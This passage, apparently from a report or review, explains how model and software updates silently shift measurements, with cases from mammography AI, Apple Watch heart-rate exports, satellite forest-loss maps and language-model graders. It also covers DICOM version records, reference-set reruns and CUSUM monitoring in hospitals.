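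That objection is weaker when a hospital is comparing two versions of a model. It can run both on the same stored cases with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did, and see which is right more often overall and in each group. If the groups are large enough, the result is a good reason to prefer one version for today's decision. The patient's earlier scores are still on the old scale, but the hospital can rescore the old images without any explanation of the model's reasoning. Update opacity is therefore most serious where nobody has kept the old inputs, or where a patient belongs to a group too small to test.

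### Drift through repeated updates

A maker may update a model many times, and small changes can add up to a large one. In drug trials, statisticians call a version of this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the previous one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is no better than a placebo.

Suppose a rule accepts any update whose sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, is at most 1 percentage point below that of the current version. A model that starts at 90% could fall to 85% after five updates that each passed the test. The decline can be faster if the maker tests each version on a different sample of 500 sick patients, because an update that is really 2 points worse will pass by chance about 31% of the time. An acceptance test that also compared each update with the original version would limit the total loss.

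Scores can drift even while accuracy improves. Version 2.1 of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 5.4% more examinations than version 1.7. Five successive updates with the same effect would increase the number of examinations scoring 10 by 30%. Compatibility can also decline over successive updates. If each update preserves 95% of the remaining correct classifications, with random losses and none later recovered, 77% of the original ones remain after five updates.

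Makers often renew their test data as well as their model, which makes a gradual decline harder to see. If performance rises, either the model has improved or the new test cases are easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measures to separate these effects. The team works at the FDA. The first two measures are:

learning = new model on new data − old model on new data

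potential = old model on old data − old model on new data.

Learning isolates the effect of changing the model, because both models are tested on the same cases. Potential isolates the effect of changing the data, and it is positive if the new cases are harder for the old model. The total change in measured performance equals learning minus potential.

In one of the paper's examples, performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the whole gain comes from easier cases. If it scores 0.6, learning is 0.2 and the gain comes from improvement in the model.

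Retention, the third measure, is the new model's average performance on all earlier test sets, weighted toward recent ones. In the team's version, each step back in time multiplies the weight by about 0.61. With two earlier sets, the more recent one gets 62% of the weight and the older one gets 38%. A model that scores 0.80 on the more recent set and 0.70 on the older one has a retention of 0.76.

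Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on models that classify X-ray images, updating each model four times while the mix of patients and equipment changed. When the mix changed gradually and the whole model could adapt, learning kept up with potential and retention stayed stable. When only the last layer could change, learning always fell short of potential and performance declined, although retention remained fairly stable. In a third experiment with faster changes, performance was highest at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that the test cases had become easier.

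These measures could reveal a decline that does not show in a single performance figure, but the weights make retention poor at detecting a gradual one. After five updates, the original test set counts for about 6% of the average, so a loss of 10 points on that set would lower retention by about 0.6 points. It is safer to report performance on the original set separately. The team also measured performance by AUC, which does not change when all scores shift together. The formulas allow other measures, and a maker whose users apply a fixed cut-off could instead use sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at that cut-off.

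## Wearables, satellite records and language models used for scoring

A hospital knows when it replaces a scanner or installs new software, and it can often run its old images through the new software. People who rely on a smartwatch, a public satellite map or a language model on a company's servers have less control. The provider decides when to change the software, may not announce the change, and may hold the only copy of the raw signal.

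### Heart-rate records that changed after the fact

Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. Researchers use it to study how the nervous system regulates the heart, because poor regulation is associated with psychiatric and other disorders. A watch calculates it indirectly. Its sensor records the pulse at the wrist, software marks each beat in the signal, and a further step turns the intervals between beats into one figure, commonly their standard deviation.

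That figure depends heavily on how the software treats errors. Six successive intervals of 800, 830, 790, 820, 780 and 810 milliseconds have a standard deviation of about 19 milliseconds. For the same pulse, if the software misses the beat between the fourth and fifth intervals, it records them as one interval of 1,600 milliseconds, and the standard deviation rises to about 355. After the same error, a version that discards implausibly long intervals would report about 17.

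Beiwe's *Exporting the same data from a wearable twice*, by the Harvard biostatistician JP Onnela, describes two exports of one person's Apple Watch data. (Beiwe is a platform Onnela developed for collecting health data from phones.) The wearer had used an Apple Watch since December 2018 and exported the whole record in September 2020 and again in April 2021. The two exports had 640 days in common, with data missing for 18 of them. The readings for the shared days had already been recorded by the first export, so their values should have been identical in both.

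The average was similar, at 52 milliseconds in the first export and 55 in the second. But the variance of the daily values fell from 1,240 to 572 (a drop in standard deviation from 35 to 24 milliseconds), and the correlation between the exports was only 0.67. These figures imply that the two values for the same day typically differed by about 26 milliseconds, or half the average reading. A study of yearly averages might still be valid after such a change, but a study that looks for unusual days or compares how much people's readings vary would not. Researchers could not correct the first export with a formula either, because a straight line fitted to it would account for only 45% of the variance in the second.

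MacRumors' *Researchers Struggle to Use Apple Watch in Studies* (2021) attributes the inconsistency to changes in Apple's algorithms, which Onnela calls "black boxes". The evidence is one person's record. An outside app exported it, so a change in that app could have contributed. Nobody outside Apple can check which step changed.

A provider can apply a new algorithm to all the data it has stored or only to new days. If it recalculates everything, each download is internally consistent, but a study that downloads new data every month and adds them to the old will mix versions. Researchers can discover this by downloading the same days twice, as Onnela did. If the provider applies the new algorithm only to new days, every download contains a break on the date of the update, and downloading the same days again does not reveal it.

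Onnela proposes collecting raw sensor data so that researchers can run the same algorithm on the whole record and on data from both iPhones and Android phones. Many commercial wearables do not give researchers access to raw data, and collecting it does not remove a shift that comes from the sensor itself, for example when the wearer buys a newer watch.

### A jump in European forest harvests

Global Forest Change is a dataset that the University of Maryland makes from images taken by the American Landsat satellites. It divides the land into squares 30 metres wide and records the year in which a square first lost at least half of its tree cover. The method has changed several times, and most changes apply only to later years. Global Forest Review's *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained* gives this history:

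| Years of loss | Method |
|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | One algorithm for the whole period |
| 2013–2014 | A model that looks for changes within four-year intervals |
| 2015–2017 | Images from the new Landsat 8 satellite; yearly detection with regionally and locally calibrated models |
| 2018–2022 | Newly processed Landsat images; improved detection with local calibration |
| 2023–2024 | A separate alert system helps to catch losses late in the year |

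In 2020, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used the dataset to estimate logging in 26 countries. Their paper, *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, reported that the area harvested each year was 49% larger in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and the harvested biomass 69% larger. They named growing demand for wood, encouraged by European policy, as a probable cause. The finding drew attention because the European Union counts on its forests to absorb carbon.

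The critics replied that the map had become better at detecting logging. Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests*, pointed to a major improvement in 2015 that made the algorithm more sensitive to partial losses. Foresters often cause such losses by thinning a forest, which means removing some trees and leaving the rest to grow. Thinning accounts for two-thirds of the harvested area in Sweden and Finland, which had the largest reported increases.

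A small gain in sensitivity to thinning can produce a large false increase in mapped forest loss. Suppose foresters clear-cut 100,000 hectares every year and thin another 200,000. A method that detects 90% of the clear-cuts and 5% of the thinnings shows a loss of 100,000 hectares. If an update raises the detection of thinnings to 20% and still detects 90% of the clear-cuts, the map shows 130,000 hectares, a rise of 30% without any change in forestry. A harvest that the old method missed may also appear on the map after the update, with a later date than the real one.

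Palahí and colleagues gave further reasons for doubt. The dataset shows similar jumps in the temperate forests of Asia and North America, while international timber statistics show a rise of only about 6% in Europe between the same two periods. Some of the supposed harvests were areas where storms had blown trees down or insects had killed them. Peter Potapov, one of the critics, helps produce the dataset.

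In *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al* (2021), Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues defended their original result. They had avoided the only break mentioned in the documentation, in 2011, and nobody had published the one in 2015. They also argued that a more sensitive algorithm should have raised the figures everywhere, but only 10 of the 26 countries showed a significant increase. This argument is weak because the models were calibrated regionally and countries differ in how much they thin their forests. A better argument was that loss rose by 59% in patches of at least 2 hectares, compared with 50% in smaller patches, where better detection should matter most. But a thinned stand can cover many hectares, so better detection could also raise the figures for large patches.

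As the critics had asked, the team then drew a random sample of 5,337 points in Sweden and Finland and inspected high-resolution images of each, counting only squares that had lost more than half of their trees. By this method, the area harvested each year rose by 35%, give or take 16 points, compared with 54% from counting squares on the map. They concluded that greater sensitivity explained about a third of the original increase. The sample also showed this greater sensitivity, because among the points the map had marked as loss, the share that had lost less than 90% of their trees rose from 28% in the first period to 46% in the second.

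Even the 35% figure is probably too high, because the team used Landsat's own record to decide which year a harvest had happened. If an older image missed a harvest that a newer one revealed, their check would repeat the map's error. Field crews in both countries revisit permanent forest plots about every five years and record when trees were cut. More than 120,000 of their observations later showed that the map's ability to detect harvests rose abruptly after 2015, which explains most of the reported increase.

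Three members of the team, Grassi, Cescatti and Ceccherini, claim that users had no warning. Their *Note on the JRC Nature paper on harvest* supports this by listing studies of Norway, Guyana and Japan that show the same jump between 2015 and 2016 without questioning it. The studies also support the critics' case, since a change in the map explains a simultaneous jump in three such different countries more easily than separate changes in their forestry do.

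On the day the exchange appeared, the provider published its own account, *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data* (Weisse and Potapov, 2021). It confirmed that detection had improved, particularly from 2015, and that the newer data for European forests were more sensitive to selective logging. It recommended estimating trends from a sample of inspected points or, where that is too expensive, using three-year moving averages and taking care with any comparison across 2015. A moving average smooths out years with few clear images, but it spreads a sudden false rise over several years instead of removing it. With a three-year average, a false rise of 30% becomes three yearly rises of about 10 percentage points each, which look more like a real trend.

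Weisse and Potapov also announced a version 2.0 that would apply one algorithm to every year from 2001. The University of Maryland still described it as a future version in its notes on the release that added data for 2023. Global Forest Watch (2026), which publishes the maps, has since extended the series to 2025.

### Language models that grade research proposals

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to mark essays, rank proposals or judge other models' answers. Researchers have known since 2023 that a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Chen and colleagues, whose results Cacioli cites, found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

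Zhang and Yang (October 2026) tested what happens to scores when a newer language model replaces an older one as the rater. They collected 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of each proposal and identified flaws. Zhang and Yang scored the proposals with three pairs of older and newer models. The makers had published the weights of all six, so the team could keep the rest of the measurement process the same. They fixed their prompts and analysis before seeing any scores.

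The table gives the average shift and the gap between sound and flawed proposals in standard deviations of the scores.

| Old and new model | Average shift | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | from 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | from 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | from 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

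Two of the three newer models were clearly more lenient, although many users expect newer models to be stricter. The averages are also a poor measure of the damage. Gemma's average hardly changed, yet Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Gemma 4 was also the better rater, and its scores followed the human reviewers' judgements of soundness more closely than those of any other model in the study. A laboratory might reasonably want to switch to it, but could not compare its scores with the old ones.

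Mistral Small 3.2 could no longer tell most proposals apart and gave 93% of them the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so a tie-breaking rule must have picked at least three-quarters of its top 30%. The failure was in converting its assessments into scores. The model still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than its predecessor had.

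Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the newer model's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points. For the older model, the standard deviation was 0.94 with the original wording and 0.87 with the new wording. The update did not cause the same harm when the models reviewed computer code. The prompt and the task are therefore as much a part of the version as the weights are, and a test with one prompt does not show that scores will be comparable with another.

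Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, because these models can give different scores when they grade the same proposal twice. Zhang and Yang measured this noise by running each model over the proposals a second time. Between two runs of Mistral Small 3.1, 38% of its top 30% changed, so a substantial share of the 59% turnover is not due to the update. Beyond this noise, the change of version added 14 percentage points of turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma, even though Gemma's average score shifted the least.

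One benign explanation is that a newer model knows more about a proposal's subject. If so, giving both models the same information should narrow the gap between their scores. Zhang and Yang gave the models a list of facts about each proposal and, as a control, general statements about its field that contained no information about the proposal itself. The facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. The general statements narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17, so any effect of the lists came from their presence rather than their content.

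Lists of each proposal's defects narrowed the gap for Qwen, but a planned repetition with Mistral did not reproduce this result. The test is limited because a model compiled the lists. They touched on 29% of the flaws that reviewers had identified, and the facts touched on only about 5%. Information written by experts might help more.

Adjusting the scores with a formula did not help much either. For Qwen, a straight line fitted to a few dozen proposals usually corrected most of the average shift. But even a line fitted to all the proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores had shifted.

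Zhang and Yang therefore propose a short audit before anyone relies on a new rater. It takes about 200 calls to the models and uses 48 proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary. The user goes through three questions in order:

1. Does the new model give more than half of the proposals the same score, or barely separate the sound from the flawed? If so, do not use it.
2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less well than each version agrees with itself on a repeat run? If so, rescore the old cases or keep the old model.
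3. Do more than 10% of the proposals cross the threshold for acceptance? If so, recalibrate.

The researchers set the audit's limits after seeing some of their results, so they tested it on two more pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42. They concluded that both pairs needed recalibration. They then scored 220 other proposals with the GPT pair and found a shift of 0.73 standard deviations, larger than the audit had estimated. Of the decisions to accept or reject, 33% changed, compared with 12.5% in the audit. Recalibration reduced the share of changed decisions from 33% to 19%.

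The second question also needs more work. In the GPT pair and all three original pairs, the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. A user who followed the rule literally would have had to rescore everything, even where Zhang and Yang recommend recalibration. The audit is most convincing as a quick way to catch a collapse like Mistral's.

### Telling a changed answer from a lucky one

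Cacioli accounts for noise in each item separately, using the Reliable Change Index (the change divided by the standard error of the difference, with values beyond 1.96 counted as reliable). Cacioli asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and recorded the share of correct answers to each question, then applied the index to the change in that share, treating each question as the index would normally treat a patient.

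Cacioli estimated the standard error for each version by splitting the ten runs into halves and measuring how well the halves agreed. The standard error of the difference between versions is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the errors were 0.045 and 0.031, which gives 0.055 for the difference. A question that went from 5 correct answers out of 10 to 7 has an index of 0.2 ÷ 0.055, or about 3.6.

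Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7% between these two versions. The newer version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, with no reliable change on the other 1,440. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a law firm that updated because of the higher average would have ended up with a worse tool for its work.

The method uses one standard error for every question, which is too small for questions of medium difficulty. If a model has an even chance of answering correctly each time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least 2 correct answers about half the time, and each such difference will count as reliable. The standard error is too large for questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, where even a small change is meaningful. When Cacioli estimated the error separately by difficulty, even more questions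 counted as changed. The main finding for the Qwen pair holds with either estimate, because half of the reliably changed questions changed by at least 9 correct answers out of ten, for instance from 0 to 9.

Evaluators usually ask each question once. Cacioli tested this practice on two versions of another model, Llama. Comparing single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

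### Essay scores across five model changes

A change of rater matters more when a score decides whether a student passes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on the national school-leaving exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Five pairs of models were successive versions or generations from the same maker. The agreement statistic in the table is 1 when model and human scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.

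| Old and new model | Shift in average score | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. The direction varied even within one model family, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. A school that marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6 would see scores fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores, even if the students wrote equally well.

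Before collecting data, Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change how harshly models marked but not how well they agreed with humans, so the usual quality check would miss the change. The results refuted this, as agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. This is probably because eleven of the twelve models marked more harshly than the humans, so a model that became more lenient usually moved closer to the human scores.

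Correlation, another common check, barely detected the shifts. It was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, so a school that checked only correlation would have concluded that the newer model was slightly better. Across all twelve models, correlation stayed between 0.47 and 0.56, while the models' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points.

A small paired test works better than either statistic. If a school marks the same 20 essays with both versions and compares each pair of scores, it has at least an 86% chance of detecting any of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions takes about 100 essays. Unlike a fall in agreement, the paired test also shows the direction and size of the shift, which the school needs to correct the scores.

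Sunkavalli tried such a correction by comparing each version with human scores on 100 essays and subtracting its average error. This reduced the false fall of 133 points to almost nothing on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. Scores for individual essays improved less, with the typical error across the models falling only from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's uncorrected score. Correction cut this share to 10%, but another 16% of all essays now passed despite failing by the human score. This kind of correction can correct a school's yearly average, but it does not make the model fit to decide who passes.

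The models ran on Amazon's servers, so part of a shift may come from the software that runs a model rather than from its weights. To protect a study, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying an exact version throughout. This works only while the provider keeps that version available. Sunkavalli planned to repeat the experiment with 1,400 English essays, but the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 before that part began. Sunkavalli could therefore measure the 45-point shift between Sonnet 4 and its successor only on the Portuguese essays, which both models had already scored.

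## How a monitoring pipeline detects a version change

Manufacturers do not always tell the people who read the results about an update, so a hospital needs its own way to detect one. A monitoring pipeline is a set of automatic checks on scans and results as they pass through the hospital's systems. It can compare the version labels on successive scans, rerun stored cases to see whether their readings have changed, and check current patients' results for a sudden change.

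### Version records

Hospitals store most medical images in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a format that attaches a header of labelled fields to each image. The equipment fields in DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024) include the scanner's model, serial number, software versions and date of last calibration. The software field can list every component separately, along with libraries and configuration files that significantly affect the image. Other fields describe the algorithm that produced a result and separate equipment that modified the image, such as a preprocessing server. Manufacturers can leave out many of these fields.

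| Link in the measurement chain | DICOM field | Must the maker fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner software | Software Versions | Only in some image formats |
| Separate preprocessing equipment | Contributing Equipment Sequence | No |
| Model | Algorithm Name, Algorithm Version | Yes, where the format identifies the algorithm |
| Cut-off | Algorithm Parameters | No |
| Whole device | Unique Device Identifier | No |

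The scanner's software version is optional in the general equipment fields, but DICOM's 2022 edition requires it in an enhanced set of fields that newer image formats use. DICOM requires an algorithm's name and version but not its parameters, so the header may not show a new cut-off. In the Grampian breast-screening evaluation, Kheiron set new cut-offs for its program without changing the model, so a record of only the model's version would not have shown the change.

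A version number can also be too coarse. The template for measurement reports in DICOM's *Content Mapping Resource* (2026) requires an algorithm version, but allows the maker to enter the software version of the whole workstation. When the maker does this, the recorded version changes after a model is retrained only if the workstation also gets a new version number.

Regulators also use a unique device identifier (UDI). DICOM describes it as a device identifier, which stands for the product, combined with a production identifier, which can stand for a particular release. *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), from the European Union's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains when each part must change. A modified algorithm, or any change that affects performance or the interpretation of data, needs a new device identifier. Bug fixes, security patches and efficiency improvements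 usually need only a new production identifier. But a bug fix in preprocessing could still move a reading by 1%, so a monitoring program should compare both parts of the identifier.

The program compares each new header with earlier ones from the same machine and sends an alert if any field has a new value. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic does this for some of the 17 imaging algorithms that its radiology department has developed and put into use. Staff receive an alert when a new scanner model appears or a numerical setting falls outside the range seen before.

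The pipeline has to compare the complete text of each field. In a set of about 40,000 mammography examinations, *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists Hologic software versions such as 3.4.1.8/1.4.0.7/1.7.3.10 and 3.4.1.8/1.4.0.7/1.7.4.7, which differ only in the last part. Someone also has to look at the alerts. The image headers in Grampian recorded the upgrade from release 1.7 to 1.8, but the evaluators checked them only after the recall rate had jumped.

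### What the labels miss in cloud services

With a cloud service, the provider's servers preprocess the scan, run the model and send back a number. The hospital can record any version label that comes with the result, but it cannot check whether the provider issues a new label after changing the preprocessing, a software library or the type of processor. Some services also accept a general model name and direct each request to whichever release is current.

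*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller record called MedLog, which a computer creates every time a medical model runs. It holds the model's version, the inputs and outputs, and any edits to the model at the time of use. For a language model, the inputs include the prompt. If the model looks up documents before answering, the record can name the databases it searched. Some models keep learning or store memories of earlier cases, so two runs under one version number can use different internal states. For these models, MedLog can store a snapshot of the state. For large inputs such as scans, it keeps an identifier so that staff can retrieve the image and run the model on it again later.

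The record should also cover what happens after the model has run, as one of the project's pilots shows. In Bern, Switzerland, an intensive-care program called BEACON warns doctors that a patient's circulation or breathing may fail. Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of its alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the hospital stopped sending those alarms. The number of alarms reaching doctors would have fallen by about a sixth with the same model and patients, so anyone tracking alarms per day would need to know the date of that change.

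In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) give a similar list for laboratory models. A release can produce different results because of its preprocessing code, thresholds, data interfaces, software dependencies or computing environment. They want each clinical release to have a locked model version and a record of the data and dependencies used. They also want the maker to retest its performance claims after retraining, a new threshold or a change in how the inputs are mapped.

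Even a complete record shows only that something changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), a British survey of image headers from 498 machines, found a range of processing versions and settings. The headers did not show how much any of these differences would affect an AI program. A new version label is therefore a reason to measure any shift in the program's results.

### Running a reference set again

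A reference set is a fixed collection of stored cases that a hospital runs through each version. Suppose a hospital measures an organ's volume in 50 patients a day, and volumes vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10%. An update raises readings by 2% on average, and the change varies from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 1%.

The hospital runs 30 stored scans through the new version and subtracts the old result for each scan from the new one. The average difference is about 2%, with a standard error of 1% ÷ √30, or 0.18%. The shift is therefore 11 standard errors from zero, so the hospital can detect it as soon as the run finishes. Comparing each scan with itself makes the test this sensitive because it removes the 10% variation between patients. To estimate the new average as precisely from live results, the hospital would need 3,000 patients, or 60 days.

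Detecting a change can take even fewer cases. Much measurement software gives exactly the same number when it processes the same image twice, as Gronenschild and colleagues found for FreeSurfer on an unchanged computer. With such software, one altered result is enough to prove a change, and the pipeline uses the other 29 cases to measure the size and pattern of the shift. Language models and other programs with random steps need a second run of the old version to show how much results vary without an update.

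The hospital needs the standard deviation of the differences as well as their average, because rises and falls cancel out in the average. If it uses the readings to rank patients, it should also count how many pairs of cases have swapped places (thirty cases form 435 pairs). If it applies a cut-off, it should count the cases that crossed it in each direction.

Each subgroup needs its own average, so the set must include enough scans from each. If 6 of the 30 scans come from people with Alzheimer's disease, the standard error for that group is 0.41%. The pipeline would detect an extra shift of 2% in these patients but could easily miss one of 0.5%. Detecting a 0.5% shift reliably would take about 30 to 40 scans from that group alone.

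### Choosing the cases

A random sample from the archive is often a poor reference set, because archives mostly contain common cases from older equipment. In the mammography dataset described above, 45.8% of examinations came from a single software version of an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia. Release 1.8 of the newer Selenia Dimensions, the version that caused trouble in Grampian, accounted for 2.5%. A random sample of 30 examinations would have had a 46% chance of including none from that release. It is safer to choose a minimum number of cases from every scanner model and software version in current use.

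The set should also include the full range of readings, cases close to each cut-off, and cases that are difficult for the software. In the Cleveland calcium scoring study that Carey reports, for example, the team could see the improvement in stent detection only because the set included patients with stents.

Some screening programmes already have suitable collections. PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme in Britain, tests people who read mammograms with sets of difficult cases whose outcomes doctors have confirmed. Each set comes from 60 patients, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* summarises a study in which Taib, James and colleagues (2025) ran two successive versions of the program Lunit Insight MMG on ten of these sets, or 600 cases. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version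 and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of healthy women that the program correctly passed rose from 87.4% to 88.2%.

The test took far less time than a clinical trial and found no sign of a decline in accuracy, but an unchanged AUC does not show that scores stayed comparable. A hospital could check this with the same 600 cases by subtracting the old score from the new one for each case. The sets also contain many more cancers and difficult images than ordinary screening does, so a hospital could not use them to predict how many women it would recall after the update. For that, it would need a second set that reflects its usual mix of women.

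### How often to run the set

A hospital should run the test set whenever a version label changes and on a regular schedule, because some updates leave the labels unchanged. In the example, such an update could affect about 350 patients before the next weekly run, or about 50 before the next daily run. The test cases have to take the same route as patients' scans, because a separate test server may still have the old release or skip the preprocessing step that has changed.

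Occasional calibration tests can supplement continuous monitoring, but alone they would leave long gaps in which a silent update could go unnoticed. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes how testers in Moscow used both to follow a program called Celsus through its development. They had completed a fifth calibration test by January 2023, when the city's health insurance began to pay for the program's use.

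A provider that receives the same cases every week could train on them. The new version would then perform better on the reference set than on new patients. A hospital can guard against this by forbidding such training in its contract and keeping some cases back for occasional checks.

### Phantoms and repeat scans of volunteers

A hospital cannot use stored images to detect a change in the scanner. If it has kept the raw signals, it can use them to test new reconstruction software, as Hu and colleagues did, but not a new magnet, coil or X-ray tube.

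Technicians can monitor the scanner itself with a phantom. Suppose they scan one weekly and its measured volume normally has a standard deviation of 0.3%. A reading 2% above the long-term average is almost seven standard deviations away, so a single scan is enough to detect the change. On a CT scanner, the measured density of a water-filled phantom should stay close to 0 Hounsfield units. A new calibration date in the header is a good reason for an extra phantom scan.

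A phantom may not respond to a change as a patient does. A plain plastic ball has no folded cortex, and its contrast does not depend on age or disease. A scanner upgrade could leave the ball's measured volume the same but shift the boundary between grey and white matter in a patient's scan. Reconstruction software trained on patient images may also treat a simple object differently. Phantoms are therefore better for detecting scanner faults than for predicting how much a patient's measurements will change.

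For that prediction, the hospital needs measurements of the same people on both versions, like those Cai and colleagues used for breast ultrasound. Scanning volunteers is slower and more expensive than replaying files. If repeat scans of one person have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the difference between two scans has a standard deviation of about 0.7%. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.32% with five volunteers and 0.16% with twenty. Five volunteers would be enough to detect a 2% shift, but with so few, a 0.5% shift would be hard to distinguish from noise.

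### Moving averages and CUSUM

The results of current patients pass through every step from the scanner to the report. Monitoring them costs little and can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Li and Plebani mention this approach, which laboratories call patient-based real-time quality control.

In the example, the average of a day's 50 patients has a standard error of 10% ÷ √50, or 1.4%. The 2% shift therefore raises the daily average by 1.4 standard errors. If the hospital sets its alarm at 3 standard errors, each day after the update has a 5.6% chance of triggering it, so the alarm takes 18 days on average to go off.

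A moving average combines measurements from several days. Over seven days, or 350 patients, the standard error falls to 0.53%, so the 2% shift equals 3.7 standard errors. At first the average still includes days from before the update, so it typically reaches the alarm limit on about the sixth day. The hospital has to choose the length of this window in advance. A long window responds slowly to a large shift, and a short one may miss a small shift.

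A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead adds up the daily evidence for as long as it points in one direction:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here z(t) is the number of standard errors by which the average on day t exceeds its usual value. The allowance k, which the formula subtracts every day, stops ordinary variation from accumulating. People usually set it to half the shift they want to detect, here 0.7. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a run of low days does not delay the detection of a later rise. With h set to 4, the week after the update might look like this:

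| Day | z(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes on the sixth day, although no single day was more than 2.3 standard errors above normal. A second sum, which uses −z(t) in place of z(t), detects a fall in readings. By a standard approximation, this shift takes just over six days to detect on average, and the two sums together produce a false alarm about every 700 days on average. A lower h would detect shifts faster but produce more false alarms.

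The stored scans are still far more sensitive. By the sixth day, the new version has measured about 300 patients. This CUSUM would take almost four weeks to detect a 1% shift, while the 30 stored scans would show it immediately, at 5.5 standard errors. A hospital with five patients a day needs ten days to collect each group of 50, so detecting even the 2% shift would take about two months.

The false-alarm rate also holds only if the mix of patients stays similar from one day to the next. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography program, found in its prospective part that the women who attended varied substantially from week to week, which it says makes drift hard to detect. Suppose changes in the mix of patients add a standard deviation of 1% to the daily average. If the hospital ignores this when it calculates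 z(t), false alarms come roughly every 120 days instead of every 700.

Changes in medical practice can also move the average score. In Bern, BEACON's estimate of risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even in patients who deteriorated soon afterwards. If doctors ordered fewer tests at weekends, the average score would fall every weekend with no change in the model or in how ill the patients were.

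### What hospital monitoring has found

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried CUSUM charts on two commercial programs that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. Their paper, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated live use with stored X-rays from two British National Health Service organisations. Several of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

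These programs report whether a finding is present, so the team used a CUSUM for yes-or-no results. A statistical model first estimated the chance of a positive report from the patient's age and sex. One chart, for excess findings, then compared two explanations of each result: that the program was behaving as before, or that the odds of a positive report had doubled. For a patient with an expected chance of 10%, a positive report adds 0.60 to the chart's total and a negative one subtracts 0.10. A second chart looked for odds that had halved. The team simulated 5,000 drift-free sequences of results and set each chart's alarm limit so that about 5% of the sequences would trigger it.

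At the first site, which supplied 898 X-rays, the charts gave four alarms. One program reported too many cases of one kind of lung opacity and too few of two abnormalities of the aorta, the body's main artery. The other reported too many masses in the middle of the chest. Neither maker updated its model during the study, so none of the alarms came from a new model version. A change in the patients or the images could have caused them. They could also have occurred by chance, because Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts. If each program had reported 20 findings, there would have been 80 charts, and a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced four false alarms on average.

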